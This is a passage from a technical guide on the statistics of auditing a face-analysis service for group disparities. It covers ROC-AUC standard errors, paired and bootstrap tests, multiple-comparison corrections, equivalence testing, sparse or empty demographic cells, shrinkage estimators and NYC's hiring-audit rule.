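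For each positive, the auditor records the share of negatives that it outscores. For each negative, the auditor records the share of positives that outscore it. Ties count as half. The average of each list is the ROC-AUC, and the spread within the lists determines the standard error:

SE² = S₊/m + S₋/n

where S₊ is the variance of the positives' shares and S₋ the variance of the negatives' shares.

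The earlier group of eight faces had positives at 0.40, 0.80, 0.80 and 1.00 and negatives at 0.05, 0.05, 0.05 and 0.85. The positives' shares are 3/4, 3/4, 3/4 and 1, and the negatives' shares are 1, 1, 1 and 1/4. Therefore

SE² = 0.0156/4 + 0.1406/4 = 0.039

and the standard error is 0.20. About nine tenths of SE² comes from the negatives, because a single unsmiling face outscores three of the four smiling ones. With another face in its place, the ROC-AUC could have been 1.00.

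According to *On the assessment of the added value of new predictive biomarkers*, DeLong's formula omits a small term that matters less as the test set grows. The method usually agrees with Hanley and McNeil's. *Confidence limits, error bars and method comparison in molecular modeling. Part 1* compared the two methods on forty sets of results from drug-discovery software and found that they agreed very closely. The largest disagreements were in two sets with only eight and sixteen positives.

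### Paired and unpaired comparisons

DeLong's method has an unpaired form for separate sets of images and a paired form for two models tested on the same images. An auditor comparing Black women with white women needs the unpaired form because the two ROC-AUCs come from different people. An unusually difficult face in one group does not affect the other group's result.

An auditor comparing two companies' services on the same photographs needs the paired form. Blurred or ambiguous faces tend to lower both services' results together, so part of the chance variation cancels out when the auditor subtracts one ROC-AUC from the other. The standard error of the difference is then

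√(SE₁² + SE₂² − 2 × covariance)

where the covariance measures how far the two results rise and fall together. Suppose each service has a standard error of 0.03 and the correlation between their results is 0.8. The standard error of the difference is 0.019, against 0.042 for the unpaired form. A difference of 0.05 gives a z of 2.6 with the paired form and only 1.2 with the unpaired one. As MedCalc's *Comparison of ROC Curves*, a guide from a maker of statistical software, explains, ignoring the covariance can hide a real difference.

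The paired and unpaired forms are easy to mix up. *On the Role of Calibration in Algorithmic Fairness Benchmarking* (Dominique, Lam and colleagues, 2025) tested skin-cancer models across patient groups. Its methods section reverses the two forms, assigning the unpaired form to different models on the same patients and the paired form to different groups of patients. This may only be a slip in the write-up, since the same section later explains correctly when to use the paired form.

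Some questions need both the paired and unpaired forms. To test whether a new version of a service has narrowed the gap between two groups, the auditor runs both versions on the same photographs. Within each group, the change from the old version to the new one is a paired difference. The groups are still separate, so the auditor adds the squares of the two standard errors.

### Resampling people

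The formulas assume that every photograph shows a different person. Photographs of one person tend to get similar scores, so six pictures of one woman provide less evidence than one picture each of six women. *Artificial Intelligence for Breast MRI Lesion Classification* similarly warns that Hanley and McNeil's formula can understate the uncertainty for scans if some patients have several lesions.

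Repeated photographs of the same person multiply the variance of a simple average by 1 + (k − 1)ρ, where k is the number of photographs per person and ρ is the correlation between scores for the same person. With six photographs each and a correlation of 0.5, the multiplier is 3.5, so 300 photographs of 50 people give about as much precision as 86 photographs of different people. ROC-AUC doesn't follow this rule exactly, but it can lose just as much precision. FHIBE has this problem because it averages about six images for each main participant.

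The bootstrap avoids it by imitating the collection of new test sets:

1. List the people in each group, with all their photographs.
2. From each group, draw as many people as it contains, putting each person back before the next draw. Some people will come up twice or more and others not at all.
3. Include every photograph of each person drawn, and include them twice if the person came up twice.
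4. Compute both groups' ROC-AUCs and subtract one from the other.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 several thousand times.

The standard deviation of the resulting gaps is the standard error. The middle 95% of them form an approximate 95% confidence interval, and if it excludes zero, the observed gap is significant at roughly the 5% level. Robin, Turck and colleagues (2011) describe a widely used software package in *pROC* and set its default at 2,000 repetitions. In their experience, that number makes only the first significant digit of an interval reliable, and a reliable second digit takes 10,000.

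By default, pROC also keeps the numbers of positives and negatives the same in every repetition. An auditor can't always do this when drawing people, because one person may have both smiling and unsmiling photographs. If some repetitions contain no positives at all, the cell is probably too small to test.

The bootstrap also works for measures whose standard error has no convenient formula, such as the difference between a group's own ROC-AUC and its BNSP AUC. Both AUCs use the group's positives, so they aren't independent. If the auditor computes both from the same resampled people, the standard error will account for the overlap.

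Treating dependent results as independent can make chance differences look significant. Zeng, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Widespread use of invalid statistical tests in biomedical machine learning*, reviewed 210 studies that compared models by cross-validation, which repeatedly trains and tests on different parts of the same data. In 97% of them, the researchers had treated the overlapping results as independent. When Zeng and colleagues simulated models with equal performance, DeLong's test used in this way found a significant difference 21% of the time, and 77% after 30 rounds of cross-validation. An outside auditor doesn't train the service, so can't make this particular mistake, but treating six photographs of one person as six people breaks the same assumption.

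Hanley and McNeil's formula, DeLong's method and the bootstrap all give a group a standard error of zero if every positive in it outscores every negative, even if the group has only five positives and five negatives. The auditor would then overestimate how precisely the test has measured any gap between that group and another.

### Permutation tests

In a permutation test, the auditor shuffles the group labels among the photographs, computes the gap between the shuffled groups, and repeats this thousands of times. The p-value is the share of shuffles with a gap at least as large as the real one. When people have several photographs, the auditor has to shuffle the labels by person so that all of a person's photographs get the same label.

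Shuffling tests a stronger hypothesis than equal ROC-AUCs. It assumes the two groups are alike in every respect that affects the result, including their prevalence and the full distribution of their scores. *Evaluating Fairness Using Permutation Tests* (DiCiccio, Vasudevan and colleagues, 2020) showed that if the groups differ in other ways, the test can reject far too often even when their ROC-AUCs are equal.

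Suppose the true ROC-AUC is 0.90 in both groups, each group has 200 photographs, and only the prevalence differs.

| | Positives and negatives in A | Positives and negatives in B | Standard error of the gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real groups | 160 and 40 | 40 and 160 | 0.040 |
| Shuffled groups, on average | 100 and 100 | 100 and 100 | 0.032 |

Shuffling makes the groups more balanced, so their ROC-AUCs vary less than those of the real groups. The test therefore treats any gap above about 0.063 as significant, but chance alone produces a gap that large between the real groups in about 12% of audits, instead of the intended 5%.

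The auditor can remove the effect of prevalence by shuffling positives only among positives and negatives only among negatives. This still assumes that smiling faces have the same score distribution in both groups, as do unsmiling faces. If a small group has erratic scores and a large group has steady ones, the shuffled small group will consist mostly of faces from the large group, and the shuffled gaps will again be too small. A difference in score levels can have the opposite effect. Mixing two perfectly ranked groups with different score levels creates ranking errors that neither group had, which makes the test too likely to miss a real difference.

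The remedy is to divide the gap by its standard error, both in the real data and in every shuffle, and compare the real z value with the shuffled ones. DiCiccio and colleagues prove that this makes the test valid for ROC-AUC in large samples, and they suggest DeLong's method for the standard error. They also checked the remedy in a simulation with false negative rates, using two groups of 200 people with equal error rates, where 80% of one group and 20% of the other were positives.

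| Method | False alarms at the 5% level |
|---|---|
| Permutation, raw gap | 12.2% |
| Basic bootstrap, raw gap | 10.8% |
| Permutation, gap divided by its standard error | 4.9% |

The bootstrap's poor result shows that it can be unreliable on small samples, since one group had only about 40 positives and about four errors among them. DiCiccio and colleagues also tested FairTest, an open-source package that shuffles without dividing by the standard error. In simulations with no correlation between a protected attribute and a model's errors, FairTest reported one 75% of the time.

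For an audit with one photograph per person, DeLong's unpaired test is usually enough. With several photographs per person, the bootstrap over people is safer. The adjusted permutation test is a useful check when a result is close to the limit.

### Testing 140 differences at once

Suppose an auditor tests 20 concepts on eight groups (four ethnic groups, each split by sex) and compares each of seven groups with the eighth. That makes 20 × 7 = 140 tests. If the service treated all eight groups equally, the auditor would still expect 140 × 0.05 = 7 gaps to be significant at the 0.05 level. Comparing every group with every other would take 560 tests and produce about 28.

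False alarms also tend to come in clusters. If the reference group happens to contain unusually easy smiling faces, that will skew all seven comparisons for "smiling" in the same direction. Several significant results for one concept are therefore weaker evidence than they appear.

The statistician Sture Holm published one common correction in 1979, and Yoav Benjamini and Yosef Hochberg published another in 1995. In both, the auditor sorts the p-values from smallest to largest and compares each with its own limit. For the p-value at rank k among 140 tests, the limits are

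Holm: 0.05 / (141 − k)
Benjamini-Hochberg: 0.05 × k / 140

With Holm's method, the auditor works up from the smallest p-value and stops at the first one that exceeds its limit. With Benjamini-Hochberg, the auditor finds the largest p-value that is within its limit and counts it and every smaller one as significant. In this invented example, all the p-values after rank 6 exceed their limits.

| Rank | p-value | Holm limit | Significant? | Benjamini-Hochberg limit | Significant? |
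|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0001 | 0.00036 | yes | 0.00036 | yes |
| 2 | 0.0003 | 0.00036 | yes | 0.00071 | yes |
| 3 | 0.0006 | 0.00036 | no | 0.00107 | yes |
| 4 | 0.0015 | 0.00036 | no | 0.00143 | yes |
| 5 | 0.0017 | 0.00037 | no | 0.00179 | yes |
| 6 | 0.0040 | 0.00037 | no | 0.00214 | no |

The p-value at rank 4 is over its own Benjamini-Hochberg limit but still counts, because the one at rank 5 is within its limit.

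Holm's method keeps the probability of even one false alarm among all 140 tests at or below 5%. Benjamini-Hochberg allows more false alarms but keeps their expected share of the reported findings at or below 5%, provided the tests are independent or related in certain ways. An auditor who plans to publicly accuse a company of a particular disparity should use Holm's method. Benjamini-Hochberg is better for choosing concepts to retest with new photographs.

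The gap in smile scores between Black and white women has a p-value of 0.024, which would be far from significant under either method if the comparison were one of these 140 tests. Passing Holm's strictest limit takes a z of about 3.6 instead of 1.96. Detecting a difference between ROC-AUCs of 0.85 and 0.90 would then take about 1,130 positives and 1,130 negatives per group, up from about 450 of each. It is often better to choose a few concepts and comparisons before seeing any scores. The auditor must also count every test they run, including the ones left out of the published results. pROC compares two curves at a time, and the user has to apply any correction separately.

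### Why the largest gap is too large

Many audits lead with the gap between the best and worst groups, which chance alone can produce. Suppose the service has the same true ROC-AUC for all eight groups, and each group's estimate has a standard error of 0.03. On average, the highest estimate will be about 0.043 above the true value and the lowest about 0.043 below it, so the expected gap is about 0.085.

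For two groups chosen in advance, a gap of 0.083 would be significant at the 5% level. An auditor who applies that threshold to the best and worst of the eight groups will find a "significant" difference about half the time, even if the groups do not truly differ. To keep the false alarm rate at 5%, the threshold for the gap between the best and worst groups would have to be about 0.13.

The bias grows with the number of groups. At the same standard error, the expected gap is 0.034 for two equal groups, 0.062 for four and 0.112 for twenty. An audit can therefore seem to show more disparity by ethnicity than by sex just because it compares more ethnic groups than sexes. Splitting a fixed number of photographs among more groups also increases each group's standard error, which makes the bias worse. Hall and colleagues saw the effect of small samples in their study of household photographs from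 around the world. Before they removed rare objects, many of the largest gaps between continents were for concepts with few samples.

Lum, Zhang and Bower (2022), in *De-biasing "bias" measurement*, examined six ways of summarising differences across groups, including the gap between the best and worst. In simulations, all six overstated the true differences. Lum and colleagues corrected the variance across groups, because its bias has a simple formula:

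corrected variance = observed variance − average SE²

If eight ROC-AUCs have an observed variance of 0.0010 and each has a standard error of 0.03, the corrected variance is 0.0010 − 0.0009 = 0.0001. The standard deviation falls from 0.032 to 0.010. If the subtraction gives a negative number, the corrected variance is zero.

Computing a bootstrap confidence interval for the corrected value requires subtracting more than the average SE², because each bootstrap repetition adds chance variation to data that already contain some. Lum and colleagues derived a "double-corrected" version for proportions, such as error rates, that subtracts nearly twice as much. They tested it on 5,000 simulated people in 100 groups.

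| Simulated groups | 95% intervals containing the true variance, single correction | Double correction |
|---|---|---|
| Equal performance, equal sizes | 0% | 99.7% |
| Equal performance, unequal sizes | 0% | 99.3% |
| Unequal performance, equal sizes | 68% | 94.9% |
| Unequal performance, unequal sizes | 60% | 93.0% |

Lum and colleagues then trained a model to predict income from US census records. Its true positive rate appeared to differ by race and by age, but after the double correction, both intervals for the variance included zero. Some groups were tiny, with the oldest making up only 0.1% of the test data. For ROC-AUC, an auditor could subtract about twice the average squared standard error, as estimated by DeLong's method, but they didn't test that.

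That correction applies to the overall spread, so it doesn't give the true size of the gap between the best and worst groups. An auditor can estimate that gap by randomly splitting the people in the test set into two halves, using one half to identify the two groups and the other to measure the gap between them. The luck that made a group look worst in the first half won't carry over to the second. The estimate has a larger standard error, however, because it uses only half the people.

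### Small differences and claims of no disparity

A statistically significant gap can be too small to matter. With about 4,100 positives and 4,100 negatives in each group, the difference between ROC-AUCs of 0.90 and 0.89 is significant at the 5% level. At the lower value, the service misorders one more in every hundred pairs of a positive and a negative image, which few users of a photo search would notice. MedCalc calls a difference of 0.03 negligible in most clinical settings and one of 0.10 or more substantial, but those figures are for medical tests. An auditor of smile scores should judge importance by the consequences, such as how many more smiling faces a customer would miss in one group than in another.

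The opposite mistake is to treat a gap that isn't significant as proof of equal performance. The small audit at the start of this section found no significant difference, but its data were also consistent with a true gap of 0.15. If a non-significant result counted as a pass, a company could pass just by using very few photographs.

To support a claim of no disparity, the auditor needs an equivalence test. Before seeing the results, the auditor sets a margin, the largest gap that would not matter. The null hypothesis is that the true gap is at least as large as the margin, so the auditor needs evidence that the gap is smaller. The auditor computes a 90% confidence interval for the gap and claims equivalence only if the whole interval is inside the margin. A 90% interval corresponds to a 5% test at each end.

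With a margin of 0.03 in either direction, four invented audits would give these results.

| Gap | Standard error | 95% interval | 90% interval | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.051 | −0.05 to 0.15 | −0.03 to 0.13 | Neither a difference nor equivalence |
| 0.00 | 0.014 | −0.03 to 0.03 | −0.02 to 0.02 | Equivalent within the margin |
| 0.01 | 0.004 | 0.002 to 0.018 | 0.003 to 0.017 | A real difference, but within the margin |
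| 0.08 | 0.015 | 0.05 to 0.11 | 0.06 to 0.10 | A real difference, larger than the margin |

Equivalence tests need a lot of data. If both groups have a true ROC-AUC of 0.90, the auditor needs about 970 positives and 970 negatives per group for an 80% chance of showing equivalence within 0.03. A margin of 0.05 reduces this to about 350 of each. Because this gives the auditor a reason to choose a wide margin, the auditor should publish the margin and the reason for it before collecting any scores.

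A claim that a service is equivalent across all groups requires every comparison to pass. The comparisons don't need Holm's correction, because a single failure blocks the claim. But if each of seven independent comparisons has an 80% chance of passing, all seven will pass only about 21% of the time, even when the groups are truly equal.

### Estimating a gap with fewer requests

BAFA, Hartmann and colleagues' request-saving method, also produces an interval for the ROC-AUC gap. They train its two stand-in models, one to produce the largest gap consistent with the scores received so far and the other to produce the smallest. The true gap should lie between these two values, and the interval narrows as more scores come in.

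Hartmann and colleagues tested BAFA only on text. On online comments, the interval contained the true gap at least 95% of the time. It did so less often on biographies scored by GPT-4.1-mini, and the researchers warn against treating the interval as a guarantee when the stand-in model differs greatly from the model under audit. On the biographies, BAFA was also less accurate than ordinary sampling for roughly the first 100 requests. An audit of faces would need stand-in models that can process images.

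BAFA's interval also measures a different uncertainty from a standard error. It describes how much the gap could change once the service has scored the rest of the pool. If an auditor sent all 200 photographs in a pool, no scores would be left to guess and the interval could shrink to almost nothing. The standard error of the gap could still be 0.05, because another 200 faces would have given a different gap.

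## Groups with few or no examples of a concept

For some groups, a concept's ROC-AUC can't be calculated or is too imprecise to use. In the table of 800 photographs, the cells for women and "beard" are empty, and the cell for Black women and "angry" has only four positives. The ROC-AUC for that cell is 0.81, with a standard error of 0.13 by Hanley and McNeil's formula, so the true value could be anywhere from about 0.55 to 1.

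Groups with few or no examples of a concept become more common as the groups get narrower, as they did in FairFace and FHIBE. In *A structured regression approach for evaluating model performance across intersectional subgroups*, Herlihy, Truong and colleagues (2024) split 5,000 hospital patients by sex, age and ethnicity, and nearly half of the 32 groups had fewer than 25 people. They note that auditors tend to leave such groups out or merge them into a category like "other".

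### Why a cell is empty

Some concepts rarely occur in a particular group. Few women have a visible beard, for example, so collecting another thousand photographs of women probably won't provide enough examples. Customers will also rarely send photographs of women with beards.

A sample can miss a concept by chance, so a count of zero doesn't prove that the concept is rare in the group. If 1% of a group wore sunglasses, a random sample of 200 photographs would include none of them 13% of the time. As a rule of thumb, zero positives in n photographs is consistent with a prevalence of up to about 3/n, or 1.5% for 200 photographs. The auditor needs outside knowledge of the group to tell whether the concept is rare or the sample happened to miss it.

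A group may have no examples of a concept because nobody labelled the concept. FHIBE, for example, has no labels for smiling. If a program treats a blank label as "absent", every smiling face becomes a negative, and each smile that the service correctly detects counts as a false positive.

A misspelt concept name or a minimum score in the request can cause the service to return no scores, even when the photographs and labels are fine. The auditor should correct the request and send it again.

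Published tables often don't show which of these causes applies. In *Auditing and Mitigating Bias in Gender Classification Algorithms*, Bahiru, Sinshaw and colleagues (2025) trained one sex classifier on UTKFace and another on FairFace. Their results have dashes for ages 0–2 and over 70 in both columns, which they attribute to the two datasets lacking those ages. But Krug and Stober's counts showed that FairFace's training images include people over 70. The dashes may therefore mean "too few" rather than "none", and a count in each cell would have shown which.

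### What can go in an empty cell

ROC-AUC is undefined (0/0) for a group with no positives or no negatives, because there are no positive-negative pairs to compare. A group has no negatives for smiling, for example, if everyone in the collection poses with a smile.

When a group has no examples of a concept, the audit can't support any number entered in that cell. A 0 means the worst possible ranking, 0.5 means guessing, and the mean of the other cells means that the service does about as well as usual. For women and "beard", each of these would describe how well the service ranks photographs of bearded women, but the test set has none.

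The auditor can still measure false positives, because all 400 women are negatives for "beard". If the service reports a beard on 6 of them at the customer's threshold, the false positive rate is 1.5%, which the auditor can compare with the rate for the 260 men without beards. If it reports none, the true rate is probably below 3/400, or 0.75%.

The auditor can also use cross-group AUC. Comparing the 140 bearded men with the 400 women gives 56,000 pairs and would show whether some women get higher beard scores than some bearded men, but not whether the service can recognise a beard on a woman. For a group with positives but no negatives, the auditor can report the false negative rate and compare the group's positives with other groups' negatives.

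### The averaging trap

An auditor who summarises each group by its average ROC-AUC can get the comparison backwards if one group is missing a difficult concept.

| | Smiling | Eyeglasses | Beard | Average of available cells | Average of shared concepts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Men | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.70 | 0.850 | 0.925 |
| Women | 0.93 | 0.88 | missing | 0.905 | 0.905 |

The service works better for men on both concepts that the two groups share. Its overall average is higher for women, 0.905 to 0.850, because only the men's average includes "beard", the hardest concept. Comparing these two averages is an easy mistake to make because many data-analysis programs skip blank cells when they compute an average.

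If the blank cell is filled in, the value chosen determines whether men or women have the higher average. The women's average would be 0.60 with a 0 in the cell, 0.77 with 0.5, and 0.89 with the mean of the five measured cells. Men's average is higher in the first two cases, and women's is higher in the third.

If one group has no examples of an easy concept, the comparison is distorted in the opposite direction. If the men's ROC-AUC for "beard" were 0.99, their average would be 0.947 and their lead would be 0.042, twice their lead on the shared concepts.

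*Can You Rely on Your Model Evaluation?* (2023) proposes testing models on synthetic records when real ones are scarce, and compares the resulting estimates with those from real test data alone. In an experiment on census data, many cells were blank because each group needed at least 100 real records. The comparison skipped those cells, which, as the paper acknowledges, favored the estimates from real data.

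Averaging only the shared concepts avoids that problem, but it can leave few concepts to average. If one cell in ten is empty at random, an audit of 20 concepts and eight groups will have, on average, fewer than nine concepts shared by all the groups. Comparing two groups at a time keeps about 16, but each comparison then covers a different list, so the auditor can't say which pair has the largest gap. "Beard" also drops out of the summary, so the auditor should report the men's poor result of 0.70 separately.

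Another option is to report bounds. Suppose the third concept were sunglasses, with the same figures, and the sample happened to include no women wearing them. The model would still have a true ROC-AUC for women on that concept, and it must be between 0 and 1, so the women's average over three concepts is between 0.60 and 0.94. That range includes the men's average of 0.85. The women's average is higher only if their missing value is above 0.74, and readers can judge how likely that is. Bounds are less useful for women and "beard", because customers will seldom encounter women with beards.

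### More images, merged groups and minimum counts

If the sample missed a concept, the best remedy is to collect more photographs, but this can take a lot of work. Only 2% of the Black women in the example look angry, so the auditor would need about 2,500 photographs of Black women to find 50 positives. Searching specifically for angry faces is quicker, but it creates new risks:

- If the auditor uses the service under test to find candidates, it will mostly return faces that it already recognises as angry, and the ROC-AUC will be too high.
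- If the angry faces come from films and the calm ones from staff portraits, the service may separate them by lighting or pose.

Bahiru and colleagues filled gaps by combining FairFace and UTKFace with other public collections, aiming to represent 189 combinations of age, race and gender equally. They still couldn't find data for a third gender category. They wanted a better training set, but an auditor could build a test set the same way. But if most of one group's pictures come from a single source, poor image quality in that source will look like a disparity.

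Merging groups provides more examples without new data. Black and white women together have nine positives for "angry" and 391 negatives, which form 3,519 pairs of one positive and one negative. Half of these pairs compare a Black woman with a white woman, so a difference in the two groups' score levels would affect the result. Counting only the pairs within each group avoids this and gives 0.88, between the groups' separate values of 0.81 and 0.93. Neither method can show a disparity between Black and white women, because both combine the two groups into a single result.

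Many researchers instead set a minimum count and drop everything below it. Hall and colleagues required 50 images per group for each concept in their two larger collections and 30 in the smaller one. In *What Must a Fairness Audit Report When Demographic Data Is Incomplete?*, Tomar (2025) kept groups with at least 25 records. There is no standard minimum because, as Hall and colleagues explain, a higher one narrows the confidence intervals but covers less of the data. Hanley and McNeil's formula gives these figures for a group of 200 photographs and a true ROC-AUC of 0.90.

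| Positives | Negatives | Standard error | 95% interval, roughly |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 195 | 0.093 | ± 0.18 |
| 10 | 190 | 0.066 | ± 0.13 |
| 25 | 175 | 0.042 | ± 0.08 |
| 50 | 150 | 0.030 | ± 0.06 |
| 100 | 100 | 0.023 | ± 0.04 |

The minimum should apply to positives and negatives separately, since every row in the table has 200 images. The auditor should also set the minimum before seeing any scores, to avoid the temptation to choose a number that removes an awkward result.

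A minimum count is a reasonable way to decide which cells to test for significance, but not which cells to include in the published table, because it tends to remove the groups about which least is known.

### Shrinkage

The auditor can keep a sparse cell by combining its result with the results of other cells, which statisticians call "borrowing strength". The simplest method, shrinkage, pulls each raw result towards the mean and moves the least precise results the most.

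Suppose one group has a raw ROC-AUC of 0.70 for some concept, with a standard error of 0.10. The mean across all groups is 0.90. The between-cell spread, meaning the standard deviation of the true values after removing chance variation, is 0.03. The formula, which Herlihy and colleagues derive in an appendix, is

estimate = mean + w × (raw − mean)

w = spread² / (spread² + SE²)

Here w = 0.0009 / (0.0009 + 0.0100) = 0.083, so

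estimate = 0.90 + 0.083 × (0.70 − 0.90) = 0.88

The group's own photographs contribute only 8% of the estimate, and the mean contributes the rest. If the standard error were 0.02, w would be 0.69 and the estimate would be 0.76.

Shrinkage helps because, if true values vary by only about 0.03, a raw result 0.20 below the mean is probably due to chance. Over many cells like this one, shrinkage reduces the typical error from 0.10 to about 0.03. It also counteracts the tendency, described in the previous section, for the largest observed gap to exceed the true one.

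But suppose the service's true ranking accuracy for this group is 0.70. If the auditor repeated the audit many times with the same number of photographs, the shrunken estimate would average 0.88. Readers of the published table would infer that the service puts 12% of pairs in the wrong order, when the true figure is 30%. The 95% interval from the same formula runs from 0.83 to 0.94, which excludes the true value.

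The mistake comes from assuming that this group resembles the others, when the audit was supposed to test whether it does. The mistake may be hard to detect from the data, because the estimated spread between groups depends mostly on the larger groups. If that estimate is zero, as can happen with small samples, every group gets the same value and the table shows no disparities.

Only more data can fix this. For the group's own result to count for half of the estimate, the standard error would have to fall to 0.03, which would take about 11 times as many photographs. Until then, the auditor should report the raw result and its interval beside the shrunken estimate.

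When a group has no examples of a concept, there is no raw result, so shrinkage can only return the mean. The mean may be a sensible guess about how the service would perform, but readers will take it for a measurement unless the table clearly marks it as an estimate.

### Structured regression and SureMap

Shrinking every group towards a single mean ignores what the groups have in common. Results for Black men and for white women are both informative about Black women. Herlihy and colleagues use this in a method called structured regression, which models each group's result as

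result = baseline + effect of each attribute + effect of the particular combination

The method gives more weight to precisely measured groups and penalises large effects, so an effect remains only if the data support it. Each group keeps its raw result if there is no penalty, while a very large penalty gives every group the same weighted average. Herlihy and colleagues choose the penalty by cross-validation. The model can also include other possible explanations for a difference, such as blur or head pose in an audit of faces.

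They tested the method on a model that predicts whether a diabetes patient will return to hospital within 30 days. They treated 73,988 admissions as the whole population, drew 20 test sets of 5,000, and compared the estimates from each with the true values. Structured regression and two simpler kinds of shrinkage were much more accurate than the raw results for ROC-AUC and five other measures. The improvement was greatest in groups of 25 or fewer, where structured regression tended to do best. Its confidence intervals were up to 20% narrower than the standard ones and still contained the true value about as often as they should.

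Herlihy and colleagues also tested whether the groups differed at all. They detected no variation in ROC-AUC or false negative rates, but they warn that the sample was too small for the result on false negative rates to count as evidence of equal performance.

In their second example, they reanalysed a known disparity in the error rates of five commercial speech-recognition systems, which were highest for Black men and lowest for white women. Structured regression shrank both extremes towards the mean. The shrinkage was stronger when they averaged the 4,282 recordings by speaker, because there were only 105 speakers. They found that race and sex had a combined effect beyond their separate ones when they treated the recordings as independent, but not when they analysed the data by speaker.

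*SureMap* (Khodak, Mackey and colleagues, 2024) uses a similar model but sets the amount of shrinkage with a formula that estimates the error from the data, so it needs no held-out data. On hospital and census records, SureMap was more accurate than structured regression and the other methods tested. On speech recognition, it was about as accurate as an older shrinkage formula.

SureMap can also combine results from several customers of the same model, who each have to share only the result and count for each group. When Khodak and colleagues evaluated an income-prediction model separately in 50 US states and territories, sharing typically halved the error of the raw results, although it increased the error in two places. Auditors of an image service could pool their results in the same way without exchanging photographs.

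Khodak and colleagues warn that SureMap biases results towards less disparity, which can make a model look fairer than it is. The risk is greatest when a problem affects only one combination of attributes. If a service ranks faces poorly for Black women but not for Black men or white women, the evidence comes from a single group, so SureMap will tend to shrink that effect heavily.

The standard error of ROC-AUC depends on the numbers of positives and negatives in a group, not only on their total. In the table of minimum counts, it ranges from 0.023 to 0.093 for groups of 200 photographs. Both methods assume by default that precision depends only on the total, so the auditor should supply a standard error based on both counts.

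The standard error used for shrinkage also shouldn't be estimated from the sparse cell's own scores. If all four of a group's positives outscore every negative, that estimate is zero, and the shrinkage formula leaves the raw AUC of 1.00 unchanged. Putting the overall mean AUC of 0.90 into Hanley and McNeil's formula, with four positives and 196 negatives, gives a more realistic standard error of 0.10.

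### When people's group labels are missing

People may decline to state their ethnicity, or a dataset may not record it. Tomar studied how this affects fairness audits, using tabular data from US census surveys rather than images. The models predicted yes-or-no facts about each person, such as whether they had a job. Each simulated audit compared a plain model with four methods of reducing disparities between groups and recommended one of the five.

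Tomar ran these audits with complete labels for race and sex, then hid some and checked whether the recommendation changed. In seven scenarios, Tomar hid labels at random, leaving between 0% and 80% of them. In three others, Tomar hid far more labels for people outside the largest group than for people in it. The scenarios produced 22,400 comparisons in all.

| What changed between the two audits | Recommendation changed |
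|---|---|
| Some or all labels hidden, average of all scenarios | 37.3% |
| 80% of labels kept | 20.1% |
| No labels kept | 60.2% |
| No labels kept, counting identical models as one | 43.7% |
| All labels kept, audit rerun with a different random seed | 53.8% |

Hiding labels changed the recommendation less often than rerunning the audit did. The apparent exception, when all labels were hidden, occurred because two of the methods then produced a model identical to the plain one, so the alphabetical order of the names decided the recommendation. Tomar acknowledges that the rerun figure is somewhat inflated because a new seed also changed which records the audit used, while hiding labels did not.

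The result offers little reassurance to someone auditing faces, because Tomar hid labels only while building the models and used the complete set of labels to evaluate them. The study therefore doesn't cover cases where the auditor can't tell which group a test image belongs to. In an audit of an image service, each missing label removes a photograph from its cell. If people from one group withhold their ethnicity more often, that group's cells become sparse first.

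Tomar's point about reruns does apply here. The study examined cases where a method narrowed a gap by race or by sex but made things worse at the intersection of the two. For the method that sets a separate threshold for each group, the worst-off group in these cases differed from the plain model's 73.4% of the time. But the worst-off group also differed between two runs of the plain model 58.4% of the time. An auditor who names the worst-served group should therefore check how often that group changes when they resample the people in the test set.

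Tomar proposes nine items that every audit report should contain. Several concern choosing between methods of reducing disparity, which an outside auditor doesn't do. The most useful items here are how many labels were available, whether some groups lost more than others, and results for combined groups as well as for race and sex separately.

### The 2% rule in New York City

New York City's Local Law 144 requires employers who use automated hiring tools to get an independent bias audit every year. The auditor calculates the share of applicants selected in each category of sex, ethnicity and the two combined, then divides it by the share in the category with the highest selection rate to get the "impact ratio". A ratio below 0.80 is a conventional warning sign of discrimination in US employment law.

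The New York City Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's *Notice of Adoption of Final Rule* (2023) lets the auditor leave out the impact ratio for any category that makes up less than 2% of the data. The published summary must still give the reason, the number of applicants in that category, and their selection or scoring rate, so a reader can calculate the ratio.

In an example from the rule itself, the tool selects seven of the 17 Native American or Alaska Native women among 2,571 applicants. Their impact ratio of 0.789 is the only one below 0.80 among the 14 combined categories, and the auditor could omit it because these women are 0.7% of the data. This is weak evidence against the tool, though, because one more selection would have raised the ratio to 0.90.

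A group's percentage of the data is a poor guide to whether the group is large enough to measure. In the rule's other example, with 168 applicants, the auditor must include four Native Hawaiian or Pacific Islander men because they make up 2.4%. With 100,000 applicants, the auditor could omit a group of 1,900. The rule also would not help with the audit of 800 photographs, where every group is 25% of the data but one cell has four positives.

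*What we learned while automating bias detection in AI hiring systems* (2025) reports that auditors use the exclusion, arguing that such small groups don't allow meaningful statistics. It warns that the excluded groups are often the most vulnerable to bias. The requirement to disclose the size of these groups limits the harm, and BABL AI's *Summary of Bias Audit Results (HackerRank's Image Analysis System)* (2024) lists it among the audit's criteria. But employers may not always comply. According to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), the state comptroller concluded in December 2025 that the city's enforcement of the law was ineffective.

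### Marking the gaps in the results

An audit of faces can adopt the disclosure duty without the 2% cut-off. The table below shows one way to do this for six cells, again with invented figures. Each group has 200 photographs, and false positives are counted at the customer's threshold.

| Group and concept | Positives / negatives | Scores returned | ROC-AUC (95% interval) | Cause of the gap | What the auditor can report or do |
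|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| White men, smiling | 100 / 100 | 200 | 0.97 (0.95 to 0.99) | No gap | Full comparison with other groups |
| Black women, angry | 4 / 196 | 200 | 0.81 (0.55 to 1.00) | Sparse: too few positives | Raw result, with no claim about a disparity |
| Black women, beard | 0 / 200 | 200 | Undefined | Concept hardly occurs | False positives: 2 of 200 |
| Black men, sunglasses | 0 / 200 | 200 | Not measured | Sample missed it | False positives: 1 of 200; collect more photographs |
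| White women, open mouth | Unknown | 200 | Not measured | Nobody labelled it | Label the photographs |
| White men, hat | 35 / 165 | 0 | Not measured | Service returned no scores | Check the settings and repeat the requests |

Any average reported with such a table should cover only the concepts measured in every group, and the report should name those concepts. Shrunken estimates should go in a separate column, with a mark on any estimate for a group with no photographs of the concept.

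## Separating the person's group from the photograph

A gap in ROC-AUC between groups can come from the photographs rather than the people in them. Dim light can hide the creases around a mouth, blur can erase stubble, and turning the head can hide half of a smile. Long hair can cover part of a beard. The background and clothing can also affect scores if the model has learned to associate them with certain people. When any of these factors differs between two groups' photographs, the service can perform worse on one group even if it would score both equally well in comparable photographs.

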